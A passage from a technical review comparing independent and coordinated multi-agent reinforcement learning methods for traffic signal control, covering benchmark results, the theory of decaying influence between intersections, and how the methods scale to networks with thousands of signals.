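The same tests ran FRAP, the network inside MPLight, as a separate Q-learning agent at each intersection. It had the shortest trips of all methods in Cologne, at 88.6 seconds. On the avenue grid, its trips took 384 seconds, which closed about 70% of the gap between IPPO and CoSLight. Most of that gap may therefore come from a better network for a single intersection.

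CoSLight's tests also compare independent and central training fairly directly. Both IPPO and MAPPO use PPO, but IPPO trains each agent on data from its own intersection, while MAPPO trains the agents together on data from all intersections. MAPPO had longer trips than IPPO in Cologne (98 seconds against 91), on the avenue grid (566 against 431) and on a 5×5 grid (301 against 259). Its trips were 3 seconds shorter on the ordinary 4×4 grid, and the two performed equally well on a network in Nanshan, a district in China.

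Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, found a similar pattern on three other real road networks. Their method beat MAPPO by 12.6% and IPPO by 10.3%, so IPPO probably did slightly better than MAPPO. However, all agents received the same global reward, so IPPO was not strictly independent in their tests.

Unicorn most clearly reversed the RESCO result. Its agents observe their own incoming and outgoing lanes and learn from a reward that covers the neighbourhood. During training, their critic also receives the phases neighbouring signals choose. The table shows the average delay of completed trips in seconds.

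| Method | Cologne region | Ingolstadt region | 4×4 avenue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicorn | 8 | 66 | 113 |
| IDQN | 12 | 171 | 494 |
| IPPO | 8 | 732 | 1,489 |
| CoLight | 12 | 195 | 189 |
| MPLight | 12 | 675 | 263 |
| FMA2C | 83 | 187 | 839 |

In the Cologne region, Unicorn and IPPO performed almost equally. In the Ingolstadt region, Unicorn's delay was 61% lower than IDQN's. On the avenue grid it was 77% lower, and the true gap was probably larger, because fewer vehicles reached their destinations under IDQN and the average delay leaves out unfinished trips. IDQN also beat FMA2C on the avenue grid, the opposite of what Ault and Sharon found there.

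However, the study's agents chose a phase every 15 seconds with 5 seconds of yellow, instead of RESCO's 10 and 3. IDQN, IPPO, MPLight, CoLight and FMA2C ran with the settings from their published code. Poor settings may have hurt the independent methods here, as they may have hurt the coordinated ones in 2021. In this study, the average trip in the Ingolstadt region took 380 seconds with IDQN and 253 with Unicorn. IDQN's average was 243 seconds in the rerun by Nguyen and colleagues and 197 in RESCO's best episodes. These figures come from different set-ups and are not directly comparable, but IDQN's results vary so widely that it is hard to say how far ahead Unicorn is.

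An experiment on a 5×5 grid tested Unicorn with some of its parts removed. Without collaborative learning, the average trip rose from 321 to 384 seconds. It rose to 403 seconds without the network that extracts traffic features for each phase, and to 396 without the one that learns what is specific to each intersection. Working with neighbours clearly helped, but describing each intersection better helped at least as much.

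### A planner for the whole Ingolstadt region

The most recent test on RESCO's roads is from November 2026. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) compared five reinforcement learning methods with a planner called GNN-MPC, which uses a neural network to predict queues across the whole road network. Every 10 seconds, the intersections take turns choosing the sequence of phases that most reduces the predicted total cost, given the others' current plans. The planner then applies only the first phase of each sequence.

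In the Ingolstadt region, with two incidents per run, IDQN had the shortest travel time of the five learners, at 308 seconds including any wait to enter the network. It was followed by FMA2C at 313, IPPO at 323, MPLight at 340 and CoSLight at 477. FMA2C completed slightly more trips than IDQN, 3,856 against 3,802. The planner's travel time was 233 seconds, 75 less than IDQN's, and it completed 3,958 trips.

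The planner's 75-second advantage over the independent learners may not come entirely from coordination, because the planner also had better detection. Many roads in Ingolstadt split into short turning lanes just before the intersection. The learners measured queues only on the lanes at the stop line, so they missed cars waiting further back. The planner also counted stopped cars beyond those lanes, up to 300 metres from the stop line. Nguyen and colleagues ran the planner and max-pressure control with and without these extra counts.

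| Controller | Extra counts upstream | Travel time (s) | Completed trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDQN | no | 308 | 3,802 |
| Max-pressure | no | 310 | 3,753 |
| Planner | no | 306 | 3,794 |
| Max-pressure | yes | 268 | 3,840 |
| Planner | yes | 233 | 3,958 |

With the same detectors as IDQN, the planner was only 2 seconds faster, even though it optimised the whole network at once and received reports of the incidents, so detection was the main limit. With the extra counts, max-pressure, which needs no training, also overtook IDQN and was 40 seconds faster. As in Shams and Day's study of sensing range, an intersection gained a great deal from detecting traffic farther along its own roads.

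Once the hidden queues were visible, the planner beat max-pressure by 36 seconds, so planning ahead for the whole network helped. The two also differ in what they try to reduce and how far they look ahead, so not all of this gain comes from coordination. Nguyen and colleagues did not train IDQN with the extra counts, so it is unclear how much of the 75 seconds an independent learner could recover with them.

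On the 4×4 grid, where the lanes are long and all controllers had the same detection, the gap was usually smaller. IDQN was the best learner in three of five incident scenarios, 10 to 13 seconds slower than the planner. But in the most severe scenario, with one road closed and another reduced to a single lane for most of the hour, its travel time rose to 573 seconds, compared with 349 for the fixed-time plan, 233 for MPLight and 208 for the planner. Nguyen and colleagues had trained this version of IDQN without incidents, and they tested only one trained model per method, so this one may have been unusually fragile.

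## Experiments in which sharing information helped

In contrast to RESCO, Chu and colleagues had found two years earlier that their coordinated method, MA2C, beat every independent learner they tested by a wide margin. Later studies also found that sharing information helped, but how much it helped depended heavily on what else the researchers changed at the same time.

### A grid and 30 signals in Monaco

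Chu and colleagues trained four learners in SUMO for a million steps each, about 1,400 simulated hours, and tested them on ten further hours of traffic. The learners were MA2C, IA2C and two independent Q-learners, one with a deep network and one with a linear function. All four learners and the greedy baseline counted vehicles within 50 metres of the intersection.

The first network was a 5×5 grid of two-lane main streets and one-lane avenues. Fifteen minutes into the hour-long test, the first traffic flows began to shrink and flows in the opposite direction built up, so a pattern of green lights that suited the first half of the hour did not suit the second. Longer queues and weighted waiting times across the network made the reward more negative. The average reward was −414 for MA2C, −845 for IA2C, −972 for greedy control and −1,409 for the linear Q-learner. Chu and colleagues left out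 the deep Q-learner because it had learned nothing useful. IA2C and the linear Q-learner could not clear the congestion by the end of the hour. MA2C had somewhat longer queues early on, when traffic was light, but recovered faster later.

In Monaco, four groups of vehicles entered the network in overlapping waves. This network was harder to learn, so Chu and colleagues removed waiting times from the agents' inputs and rewards. The learners therefore tried only to shorten queues, but the results also cover delay:

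| Controller | Average delay at intersections (s per vehicle) | Average queue (vehicles) | Trips completed per second | Trip delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA2C | 23.5 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 114 |
| IA2C | 60.7 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 165 |
| Greedy control | 65.5 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 144 |
| Linear independent Q-learning | 100.3 | 1.19 | 0.44 | 207 |
| Deep independent Q-learning | 127.0 | 1.57 | 0.28 | 360 |

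MA2C's delay at intersections was 61% lower than IA2C's, but its trip delay was only 31% lower. Compared with greedy control, its delays were 64% and 21% lower, respectively.

The greedy rule beat both Q-learners on every measure in the table, although it never trains and reads only its own lanes, so missing information about neighbours can't explain why the Q-learners did so badly. Deep Q-learning had 103.5 seconds more delay at intersections than MA2C and 61.5 seconds more than greedy control. A well-trained independent learner might have had even less delay than greedy control.

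The Q-learners also had handicaps unrelated to sharing. Their replay memory held only 1,000 steps, or 83 minutes of traffic, because Chu and colleagues thought partial observability required a small memory. Unlike MA2C and IA2C, the Q-learners also lacked recurrent networks that could remember recent traffic. In RESCO, independent deep Q-learners with a standard set-up learned well on road networks of up to 21 signals.

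The Q-learners may not have been strictly independent. Chu and colleagues state that all their controllers had the same state space, which suggests that the Q-learners also received their neighbours' lane counts. If so, the gap between the Q-learners and MA2C does not measure the difference between sharing information and sharing none.

The gap between MA2C and IA2C is more informative, but MA2C both adds shared information to the inputs, through fingerprints, and removes some from the reward, through distance weighting. In the tests with CIL-DDQN, narrowing the reward from the whole network to the neighbourhood cut travel times by between 11% and 52%, so the reward change alone could account for much of MA2C's lead.

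### Two districts of Bologna

*Traffic Signal Control with Communicative Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* repeated the comparison in 2024 on two districts of Bologna: Andrea Costa, which has seven signals, and Pasubio, which is about the same size. The researchers drew each vehicle's start and destination at random, whereas Chu and colleagues had fixed the main flows in Monaco in advance. They trained ten times in each setting and tested the policies on eight new traffic patterns.

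Both kinds of independent Q-learner failed again, with queues that grew during training and settled at a much worse level than before it. According to the study, they learned from the average queue of the whole network, which makes it hard for an agent to identify its own effect. The table shows average queues for the other controllers, with traffic entering over 2,000 or 3,600 seconds.

| Network and number of vehicles | MA2C | IA2C | Greedy control |
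|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Costa, 2,000 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 20.7 |
| Andrea Costa, 3,600 | 11.5 | 19.1 | 31.0 |
| Pasubio, 2,000 | 26.6 | 67.9 | 16.8 |
| Pasubio, 3,600 | 33.8 | failed to learn | 45.1 |

MA2C beat IA2C in every setting, with queues 27% to 61% shorter where both learned. It was also more reliable. In Andrea Costa with 3,600 vehicles, IA2C succeeded in one of ten attempts, so the 19.1 in the table comes from that attempt alone. In Pasubio with 3,600 vehicles, MA2C succeeded in six attempts and IA2C in none.

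The comparison with greedy control is less favourable to MA2C. With 2,000 vehicles in Pasubio, queues under greedy control were 37% shorter than under MA2C. MA2C agents trained on 3,600 vehicles did better in this test, with an average queue of 19.2, but queues under greedy control were still shorter. With 3,600 vehicles, MA2C's advantage came from two of the eight tests, in which queues under greedy control grew to between 76 and 81. In the other six tests the averages were almost identical, 33.6 for MA2C and 33.9 for greedy control. Avoiding an occasional severe jam is valuable, but in ordinary conditions in Pasubio, MA2C gained nothing over a rule that ignores neighbouring intersections.

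In the heaviest traffic, with 4,000 vehicles entering in 2,000 seconds, MA2C failed to learn a useful policy from scratch. Agents that had trained on lighter traffic did 14% better than greedy control in Andrea Costa and 3% better in Pasubio.

The study's abstract reports that MA2C reduced the number of vehicles on the road by a factor of about 70. This figure compares trained MA2C agents with the same agents at the start of training. Both counts were taken at the end of an hour in which no vehicles entered after the first 2,000 seconds. Untrained agents leave cars queueing long after any competent controller would have cleared them, so the factor does not measure the benefit of sharing information.

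In the replication, MA2C trained more reliably than IA2C on other roads too. But MA2C again differed from IA2C in both its inputs and its reward, so neither experiment shows how much each change contributed.

### CoordLight on up to 196 intersections

CoordLight, from March 2026, is a stronger test of coordination because Zhang and colleagues compared it with recent methods on networks of 12 intersections in Jinan, 16 in Hangzhou and 196 in New York. Trips were shortest with CoordLight on six of the seven traffic data sets, and it practically tied for the shortest on the seventh. On the lighter New York data set, the average trip took 748 seconds with CoordLight, 1,180 with max-pressure control and 1,222 with CoLight.

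SocialLight was the closest competitor overall, and its trips took 2.6% to 15% longer. It is also a coordinated method, in which each agent estimates its own contribution to traffic in the neighbourhood, so this gap doesn't measure the value of sharing. Zhang and colleagues report p-values below one in a hundred million for the gap, but their test used ten evaluation episodes after training. It shows that the trained controllers differ, but not how much the result would change if each method were trained again.

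Zhang and colleagues also present shorter and more even travel times at each intersection as evidence of coordination between neighbours. But a better local controller would produce the same improvement without coordination.

Their ablation, in which they removed parts of CoordLight one at a time, comes closer to the question. It used the 16 Hangzhou intersections in heavy traffic, and each version trained for 10,000 episodes:

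- One version received plain vehicle counts instead of CoordLight's detailed description of each lane. Queues became longer and much more uneven.
- A second version lost the layers that weigh neighbours' traffic and remember earlier steps. It soon settled on a much worse policy.
- A third lost only the part of the critic that reads the phases neighbours have just chosen. Its training was slower and less stable.
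- The plain IPPO version had only ordinary network layers. It did clearly worse than the full system on queue length, speed and travel time.

Both the lane description and the neighbour-aware layers therefore matter. Zhang and colleagues plot the results as training curves without final values, so how much each contributes to the gap to plain IPPO is unknown. Even with those values, the two effects would be hard to separate. The second version loses both its memory and its attention to neighbours, and memory can also help an isolated agent predict arrivals. The plain IPPO version may still receive its neighbours' traffic data, since the paper's definition of an independent learner's observation includes it. All five versions appear to share weights and to count the queues on outgoing roads in their reward.

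The main results in the same paper give a rougher breakdown, but with numbers. They cover MPLight, which sends no messages, CoLight, which does, and "Advanced" versions of both, which receive the current phase and better data on the traffic near the intersection. The table shows average travel times in seconds.

| Data set | MPLight (no messages) | Advanced-MPLight (no messages) | CoLight (messages) | Advanced-CoLight (messages) |
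|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 301 | 250 | 276 | 254 |
| Jinan 2 | 259 | 231 | 237 | 234 |
| Jinan 3 | 261 | 228 | 278 | 245 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 343 | 285 | 271 | 270 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 282 | 297 | 297 | 309 |
| New York 1 | 1,168 | 1,305 | 1,222 | 1,025 |

Better traffic data cut MPLight's travel time by 11% to 17% on the first four data sets but lengthened it by 5% and 12% on the other two. When both methods used that data, the one in which intersections exchange messages had travel times 1% to 7% longer than the other's on four data sets, 5% shorter on Hangzhou 1 and 21% shorter in New York.

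The New York result is the best evidence in this table that messages help more in a large, congested network. But the two methods also use different neural networks, and Advanced-MPLight did worse in New York than ordinary MPLight, so part of the 21% difference may reflect a training problem.

### Taking the neighbours' data away from VLALight

The most direct recent test is *VLALight*, published in September 2026. It uses a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in images and text and returns an action. At each intersection, the model processes short videos from four roadside cameras and chooses a phase every 30 seconds. All intersections use the same weights.

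The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, in two stages. It first learned to count vehicles in the videos and to imitate a larger model's decisions. It then improved through reinforcement learning in simulated traffic in Jinan and Hangzhou. The reward combined the reduction in the queue at the model's own intersection with the reduction across the whole network.

Each agent also receives two kinds of information from neighbouring intersections. One is a camera frame showing vehicles that may soon arrive but are not yet in the agent's own view. The other is a summary of the vehicles and queues on the roads that feed into its own, with the estimated travel time from each. The researchers removed this information and measured the effect on the two New York data sets. Both have 196 intersections, one with about 11,000 vehicles and the other with about 16,000. The table shows the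 results in seconds.

| Version | New York 1, travel time | New York 2, travel time | New York 2, waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training stage only | 1,171 | 1,440 | 1,165 |
| Both stages, no data from neighbours | 1,068 | 1,318 | 1,114 |
| Both stages, different practice scheme | 985 | 1,296 | 938 |
| Full VLALight | 976 | 1,240 | 880 |

Removing the neighbours' data hurt performance the most. With the data, trips were 92 seconds (8.6%) shorter on the first data set and 78 seconds (5.9%) shorter on the second, where waiting time also fell by 21%. Removing the network-wide part of the reward raised waiting time on the second data set by only 5%, from 880 to 924 seconds. In this system, sharing neighbours' traffic data helped much more than including the network's queues in the reward.

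This is a cleaner test than any comparison of MA2C with IA2C because the model, the shared weights and the rewards stay the same. However, the researchers do not say how many times they trained each version. The third row of the table gives an idea of how far results can move for other reasons. That version differs from the full system only in how often it practised quick answers and longer written reasoning, but it was 9 seconds worse on the first data set and 56 seconds worse on the second. The second figure is not far below the 78 seconds for the neighbours' data.

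The paper is also unclear on whether the version without neighbours' data had that data during the first training stage. If it did, some of the loss may come from removing an input the model had learned to rely on. The researchers ran this test only in New York, where trips take 16 minutes or more, the roads are badly congested, and they expected coordination to matter most.

The same paper compares two controllers based on large language models, which read a text description of the traffic and choose a phase. LLMLight decides for each intersection separately. *CoLLMLight* was the first system in which such agents cooperate across intersections. On four of the data sets from Jinan and Hangzhou, travel times with cooperation ranged from 1.4% shorter to 0.5% longer. In New York, they were 4.1% and 6.2% shorter. The two systems also reason differently, so the gain may not come entirely from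 sharing. However, it is close to VLALight's and is likewise larger in large networks than in small ones.

Results for older methods in the paper show that a single comparison is weak evidence. In New York, CoLight's trips were 16% shorter than MPLight's in the VLALight tests and 5% longer in Zhang and colleagues' tests, with nearly the same traffic. The VLALight tests used SUMO and a decision every 30 seconds, while the CoordLight tests used CityFlow and a decision every 5 seconds. In the earlier CIL-DDQN tests, agents without messages beat CoLight on all three networks. Information from neighbours does not guarantee good control either. CityLight, which was built to use it, was slower than max-pressure control on all seven data sets in the VLALight paper.

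### Ranking the comparisons

The table ranks the comparisons by how well they isolate the effect of sharing information, starting with the best. It includes several from earlier traffic simulation experiments because they rank near the top.

| Comparison | What else differed | Result with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Vanneste and colleagues: two signals with and without messages | almost nothing; five runs each | waiting penalty 22% smaller |
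| Jiang and colleagues: predicted arrivals or no messages | nothing in the method, but only the best of four runs counted | trips 0.4% to 3.3% shorter on four networks; on a fifth, agents without messages apparently failed to learn |
| VLALight with and without neighbours' data | possibly the first training stage; number of runs unknown | trips 5.9% and 8.6% shorter |
| Hu and colleagues: memory with and without messages | the way agents update | trips less than 1% shorter with full detection, up to 5.5% shorter with blind lanes |
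| CoLLMLight and LLMLight | reasoning method | trips from 0.5% longer to 6.2% shorter |
| Advanced-CoLight and Advanced-MPLight | neural network | trips from 7% longer to 21% shorter |
| CoordLight and plain IPPO | memory, attention and the critic's input | clearly better, no figures |
| MA2C and IA2C, Monaco and Bologna | the reward; both may read neighbours' lanes | queues 27% to 61% shorter |
| MA2C and independent Q-learners, Monaco | algorithm, memory, replay and reward | delay at intersections 77% to 81% lower |

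The studies use different measures, so their figures are only roughly comparable. The gains are still mostly larger in studies that do less to isolate the effect of sharing information. The largest come from studies in which the learner without sharing also had a different reward or algorithm, or trained unreliably.

Gu and colleagues used a promising design that doesn't fit into the ranking. They added communication modules to two existing controllers, used the original controllers as the baseline, and report that the modules improved both on grids of 16 and 48 intersections. However, each agent controls a whole region, so the gain comes from agents that already coordinate several signals. The modules also process more detailed data about where vehicles are on each lane.

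### The case for coordination

Experiments that removed only the neighbours' input and kept the rest of the system are better evidence for coordination than the large gaps in Monaco. Removing that input worsened performance on both New York data sets in the VLALight tests, on the four networks where Jiang and colleagues' agents could learn without the predicted arrivals, and at the two signals in Vanneste and colleagues' experiment. These studies used different simulators, learning algorithms and kinds of message, so an accident of tuning is unlikely to explain the loss in all of them.

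In VLALight's ablation, the agents without neighbours' data still shared weights and learned from a network-wide reward. Strictly independent agents would have neither, so the ablation may understate the total loss from not sharing information.

The main objection is that the researchers designed and tuned these systems to use neighbours' data, then removed it without redesigning what was left. An independent learner tuned just as carefully, perhaps with a longer memory or longer-range detectors, might have recovered some of the loss. In the Ingolstadt tests by Nguyen and colleagues, extra detection on an intersection's own roads shortened trips under max-pressure control by about 14%, more than VLALight gained from its neighbours' data.

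### An estimate of the gain

The better-controlled comparisons suggest that giving agents their neighbours' traffic data shortens the average trip by 0% to 9%. On networks of up to a few dozen signals with good detection, the reduction is probably between 0% and 3%. On large, congested networks, or where many detectors have failed, 4% to 9% is more likely.

The far larger 22% gain at Vanneste and colleagues' two signals was in waiting time, which is only part of a trip. On the second New York data set, using the neighbours' data cut waiting time by 21% and travel time by 6%. If the ratio were similar at the two signals, travel time there would also have fallen by about 6%.

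These ranges are uncertain, partly because only one of the clean tests covers a network of more than a hundred signals, and that test gives no figure for how much results vary between training runs. Agents with very short detection ranges may gain more from sharing, as in the 50-metre tests by Bokade and colleagues, where the best messages cut queues on the grid by 74%. Unicorn's collaborative learning shortened trips by 16%, but that component may do more than pass on neighbours' data.

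Sharing can also lengthen trips, as learned messages did by 7% on one of the networks that Jiang and colleagues tested. The estimate covers only the sharing of data during operation, which requires a link between intersections. None of these experiments compares a strictly independent learner with one that differs only in sharing weights during training.

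## From a few intersections to thousands

The estimated gain from neighbours' data on large networks rests mainly on tests with 196 signals in New York, where the roads are also more congested and the trips longer than in Jinan or Hangzhou. Networks of different sizes usually differ in five ways at once:

- The number of agents rises, so more programs learn and explore at the same time.
- The spacing between signals changes. Short roads deliver a neighbour's cars sooner, and they fill up sooner.
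- Traffic may come closer to saturation, the point at which cars arrive as fast as the signals can let them through.
- Layouts become more varied, with more three-way junctions and odd angles.
- Trips get longer and pass more signals.

Trip length mainly affects how results look. Suppose poor timing delays each car by 5 seconds at every signal. A trip through 5 signals then takes 25 seconds longer and a trip through 40 takes 200 seconds longer, although the signals are equally bad. If the spacing between signals is the same, the delay is the same percentage of both trips. Savings in seconds are therefore hard to compare between a district and a whole city. Long trips also often don't finish within a one-hour simulation, so an average over completed trips leaves them out.

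The other four can change how well an independent learner does.

### Many agents exploring at once

If every agent picks a random phase with probability ε during training, the chance that at least one of N agents is exploring at a given decision is

1 − (1 − ε)^N

With ε = 0.05, at least one of the 21 agents in the Ingolstadt region is exploring 66% of the time. With 196 agents, at least one is exploring more than 99.99% of the time. An agent in a large network therefore almost never trains while all the others act as they will after training.

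This is less serious than it sounds, because a random phase on the other side of the city has no immediate effect on an agent's own queues. The agent's cars come from the adjacent intersections, and the probability that at least one of four adjacent agents is exploring is only 18.5%, whether the network has 25 signals or 10,000. The size of the problem depends on how far the effect of a random phase travels, as the table shows for an agent in the middle of a large grid.

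| Influence reaches | Other agents in range | At least one exploring, ε = 5% | At least one exploring, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 road | 4 | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| 2 roads | 12 | 46% | 11% |
| 3 roads | 24 | 71% | 21% |
| 4 roads | 40 | 87% | 33% |
| a whole network of 196 signals | 195 | over 99.99% | 86% |

If each intersection mainly affects those nearby, a larger network need not by itself hurt an independent learner. The same reasoning applies to actor-critic agents, which have no exploration rate ε but sample their signal phases from a probability distribution.

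A global reward removes this protection. In the earlier example, such a reward required 1,250 tries per phase with 25 signals. It would require 9,800 with 196 signals and nearly 700,000 with 13,952, the size of the largest network in this section.

### How influence fades with distance

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) formalizes the idea of local influence. In its model, each agent has its own state, and its next state depends only on what it and its neighbours are doing now. Each agent acts only on local information. In the paper's traffic example, each agent is a road, and its state is the number of cars waiting to make each turn.

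Let Qᵢ be the return that agent i can expect, given the states and actions of everyone in the network. Now change the states and actions of all agents more than κ steps away in the network. Influence has the exponential decay property if this changes Qᵢ by at most

c × ρ^(κ+1)

for some constants c and ρ, with ρ below 1.

Qu and colleagues prove that every network with local interactions has this property, with ρ equal to the discount factor γ. The reason is simple. Influence moves at most one road per time step, so a change κ + 1 roads away cannot reach agent i before step κ + 1. By then, discounting has reduced the weight of the reward to γ^(κ+1). If rewards lie between 0 and r̄, the total difference from that step onwards is at most

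r̄γ^(κ+1) + r̄γ^(κ+2) + … = r̄ / (1 − γ) × γ^(κ+1)

The bound is very weak for traffic signals. The term r̄ / (1 − γ) is the largest return an agent could get, so γ^(κ+1) is the share of it that agents more than κ roads away might control. With γ = 0.99, agents beyond the immediate neighbours could still control 98%. The share falls below 10% only for agents at least 230 roads away, or at least 22 roads away with γ = 0.9, as in the CIL-DDQN tests. No two intersections on a 5×5 grid are more than 8 roads apart.

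A stronger result needs the further assumption that each agent's situation soon stops depending on how it started. Suppose the gap between the probabilities of agent i's state and action after t steps and their long-run values shrinks in proportion to μ^t. Influence then fades at the rate ρ = γμ. With γ = 0.99 and μ = 0.8, ρ is 0.79, and ρ^(κ+1) falls below 10% at ten roads instead of 230.

Qu and colleagues use the property to train agents. Each agent's critic takes as input the states and actions of agents up to κ roads away. The agent sums the value estimates of all agents within that distance, so its training accounts for their queues as well as its own. After training, each agent acts on its own state, without communicating with the others. With κ = 0, the method is the same as independent learning.

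The training converges to a point where small changes to the policies no longer help much, with an error proportional to ρ^(κ+1). For an independent learner, κ = 0 and the error term is ρ itself, so the guarantee is weak unless influence fades quickly. The training can also converge to an inferior equilibrium.

*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) extends the result to agents that do not discount the future, showing that influence decays exponentially if the interactions between agents are weak enough. The decay also appeared in many randomly generated problems, though these were not traffic networks. Newer methods, including one in *Causality Meets Locality* (2025), still build on this property.

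### Saturated roads and spillback

Whether the assumption about μ holds depends on how full the roads are. Suppose a road can pass 20 cars per 90-second signal cycle, and one badly chosen phase leaves 10 extra cars waiting. If 15 cars arrive per cycle, the road has room for 5 more, and the extra queue clears in two cycles, or 3 minutes. If 19.5 arrive per cycle, it takes 20 cycles, or half an hour. If 20 arrive, the extra queue never clears. As the road approaches saturation, μ approaches 1, leaving only the theorem's weak bound.

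Spillback makes this worse. When the queue reaches the upstream intersection, it also blocks cars that were heading elsewhere. Their queues grow in turn, and the blockage can spread to roads that the original mistake did not directly affect.

Spacing determines how soon this happens. At 7.5 metres per car, a 100-metre lane holds about 13 cars and a 600-metre lane holds 80. If 3 more cars arrive than leave in each cycle, the short lane fills in under 7 minutes and the long one in 40. On a street with 100-metre blocks, the same surplus could fill five blocks in a little over half an hour. One agent's error can therefore affect many others within a single rush hour in a closely spaced, saturated city centre, but may never do so in a much larger suburban network with light traffic.

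The traffic formula that Qu and colleagues use leaves out spillback. It limits the number of cars on a road, but cars that would exceed the limit disappear, so a full road never holds back the traffic behind it. Adding spillback would not break the weak bound, since a blockage still moves from one road to the next, but it could undermine the faster decay that makes the result useful. Qu and colleagues tested their method on synthetic problems and a wireless network, so they did not measure how quickly influence fades in traffic.

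### Training time

Adding agents doesn't necessarily make an independent learner's task harder, but it slows training when every agent learns in the same simulation. *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems* (Suau, He and colleagues, 2022) measured this slowdown on simulated networks of 4 to 100 intersections. Each agent trained with PPO, observed only the cars near its own intersection, and received their average speed as its reward.

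The researchers compared training in one simulation of the whole road network with DIALS, which gives each agent a small simulator of its own intersection. A neural network predicts whether a car will enter from each of the four incoming lanes. It learns from short runs of the full simulation and, in the main tests, was retrained every million steps. The table shows the hours needed for 4 million steps of training.

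| Intersections | One simulation of the network | Separate local simulators |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 47 | 2.3 |
| 49 | 105 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 261 | 5.9 |

In the shared simulation, training time grew slightly faster than the number of intersections, from 1.8 to 2.6 hours per agent. The separate simulators run in parallel, so training 100 agents took about four times as long as training 4. This requires more computing hardware, because every agent needs its own process.

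Separate simulators also led to better policies. Agents in the shared simulation often had sudden drops in performance and got stuck with poor policies, while agents in separate simulators improved steadily at all four sizes. Suau and colleagues suggest that separate simulators give agents a more stable environment, because their neighbours' behaviour changes only when the prediction network is retrained. This is some of the most direct evidence that simultaneous learning harms independent agents in traffic. The harm was smaller than in a second test with warehouse robots, whose actions affect each other more strongly.

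The agents still needed realistic arrivals. They did badly when the prediction network was untrained, and worse than normal when it was trained only once, at the start. The local simulators model cars coming in, but apparently not whether the road ahead is full of cars, so the method may work less well where spillback is common.

These tests come closest to varying only the number of agents, since the algorithm, the observations and the type of network stayed the same. They suggest that strictly independent learners can still learn well with 100 signals. But Suau and colleagues do not state whether the traffic per road was the same at every size, and they did not compare the agents with coordinated ones. A cleaner test would train an independent and a coordinated method on grids of, say, 9, 36, 144 and 576 identical intersections, keeping the road length, the number of cars per road and the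 number of signals per trip the same. The comparisons between Jinan, Hangzhou, New York and Beijing do not do this.

Input size also matters. *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2026) notes that an input covering the whole network grows in proportion to the number of intersections, while one covering only the neighbours stays the same size. With 12 lane counts per intersection, an agent that observes itself and its four neighbours receives 60 numbers, however large the network is. Observing all 13,952 intersections of the largest network would require about 167,000.

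### Separate or shared weights

With separate weights, a city with a thousand signals has a thousand neural networks to train and store, while shared weights need only one.

*CoLight* (2019) tested this choice. Besides its own method with learned messages, the study ran two simpler ones in which each agent considered only the roads at its own intersection. The two simpler methods used the same observations and reward, but in one, each agent had its own network, and in the other, all agents shared one. The table shows average travel times in seconds.

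| Network | Signals | Separate networks | One shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one-way traffic | 36 | 315 | 182 |
| Grid, two-way traffic | 36 | 262 | 243 |
| Jinan | 12 | 326 | 729 |
| Hangzhou | 16 | 345 | 395 |
| New York | 196 | could not be trained | 1,973 |

Pooling experience in one shared network helped on the regular grids, where every intersection faced a similar task. Separate networks did better in the two Chinese districts, where traffic differs more from one intersection to the next, and in Jinan they more than halved travel time compared with the shared network. In New York, sharing weights made training possible at that size, but travel time was slightly longer than the 1,950 seconds under a fixed-time plan.

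The researchers did not have enough memory and processors for the 196 separate networks, a limit of their set-up rather than of independent learning. In 2024, another team trained a separate network for each of 885 signals in about 12 hours.

### Thousands of signals

According to Chen and colleagues, no one had tested reinforcement learning on more than a thousand traffic lights before 2020. They tested MPLight on 2,510 lights in Manhattan and argued that agents could coordinate without exchanging messages if their reward was well designed.

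In *CityLight*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2024) objected that Manhattan's streets form a fairly regular and evenly spaced grid. They built four networks from maps of Beijing and Jinan and estimated the traffic from location data and roadside cameras. The largest covers almost all of Beijing within the sixth ring road.

| Network | Signals | Vehicles in the hour | Vehicles per signal | Signals per km² | Three-phase intersections |
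|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang district | 97 | 9,000 | 93 | 6.8 | 51% |
| Central Beijing | 885 | 55,429 | 63 | 11.2 | 71% |
| Jinan | 3,930 | 99,712 | 25 | 2.7 | 61% |
| Beijing | 13,952 | 143,298 | 10 | 4.5 | 70% |

The larger networks have far fewer vehicles per signal. This is a crude measure of how busy a signal is, because a trip across Beijing passes more signals than a trip across Chaoyang. But it suggests that the biggest network is not the most saturated, and that the number of agents, the spacing and the amount of traffic change together here too.

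In CityLight, all agents share one network. The method is coordinated because each agent observes the queues at adjacent intersections as well as its own, and its reward is its own average queue plus 0.2 times the average over its neighbours. Because intersections differ, the program first puts their phases in a standard order (main-road left turns, main-road straight on, cross-street left turns, cross-street straight on), so that "phase 2" means the same thing everywhere. At a T-junction, it leaves the fourth phase empty.

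Zeng and colleagues compared it with MPLight, which also shares weights but sends no messages, and with FRAP, which they ran with a separate network at each intersection. FRAP is the closest of the three to an independent learner. The table shows the number of trips completed in a simulated morning rush hour, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Fixed-time plan | Max-pressure per metre of road | FRAP | MPLight | CityLight |
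|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang (97) | 6,076 | 5,909 | 6,188 | 6,104 | 7,702 |
| Manhattan (196) | 2,343 | 3,371 | 1,957 | 3,136 | 3,962 |
| Central Beijing (885) | 18,602 | 18,950 | 17,156 | 17,535 | 21,548 |
| Jinan (3,930) | 33,681 | 33,367 | – | 30,476 | 36,742 |
| Beijing (13,952) | 60,615 | 64,613 | – | 60,652 | 70,451 |

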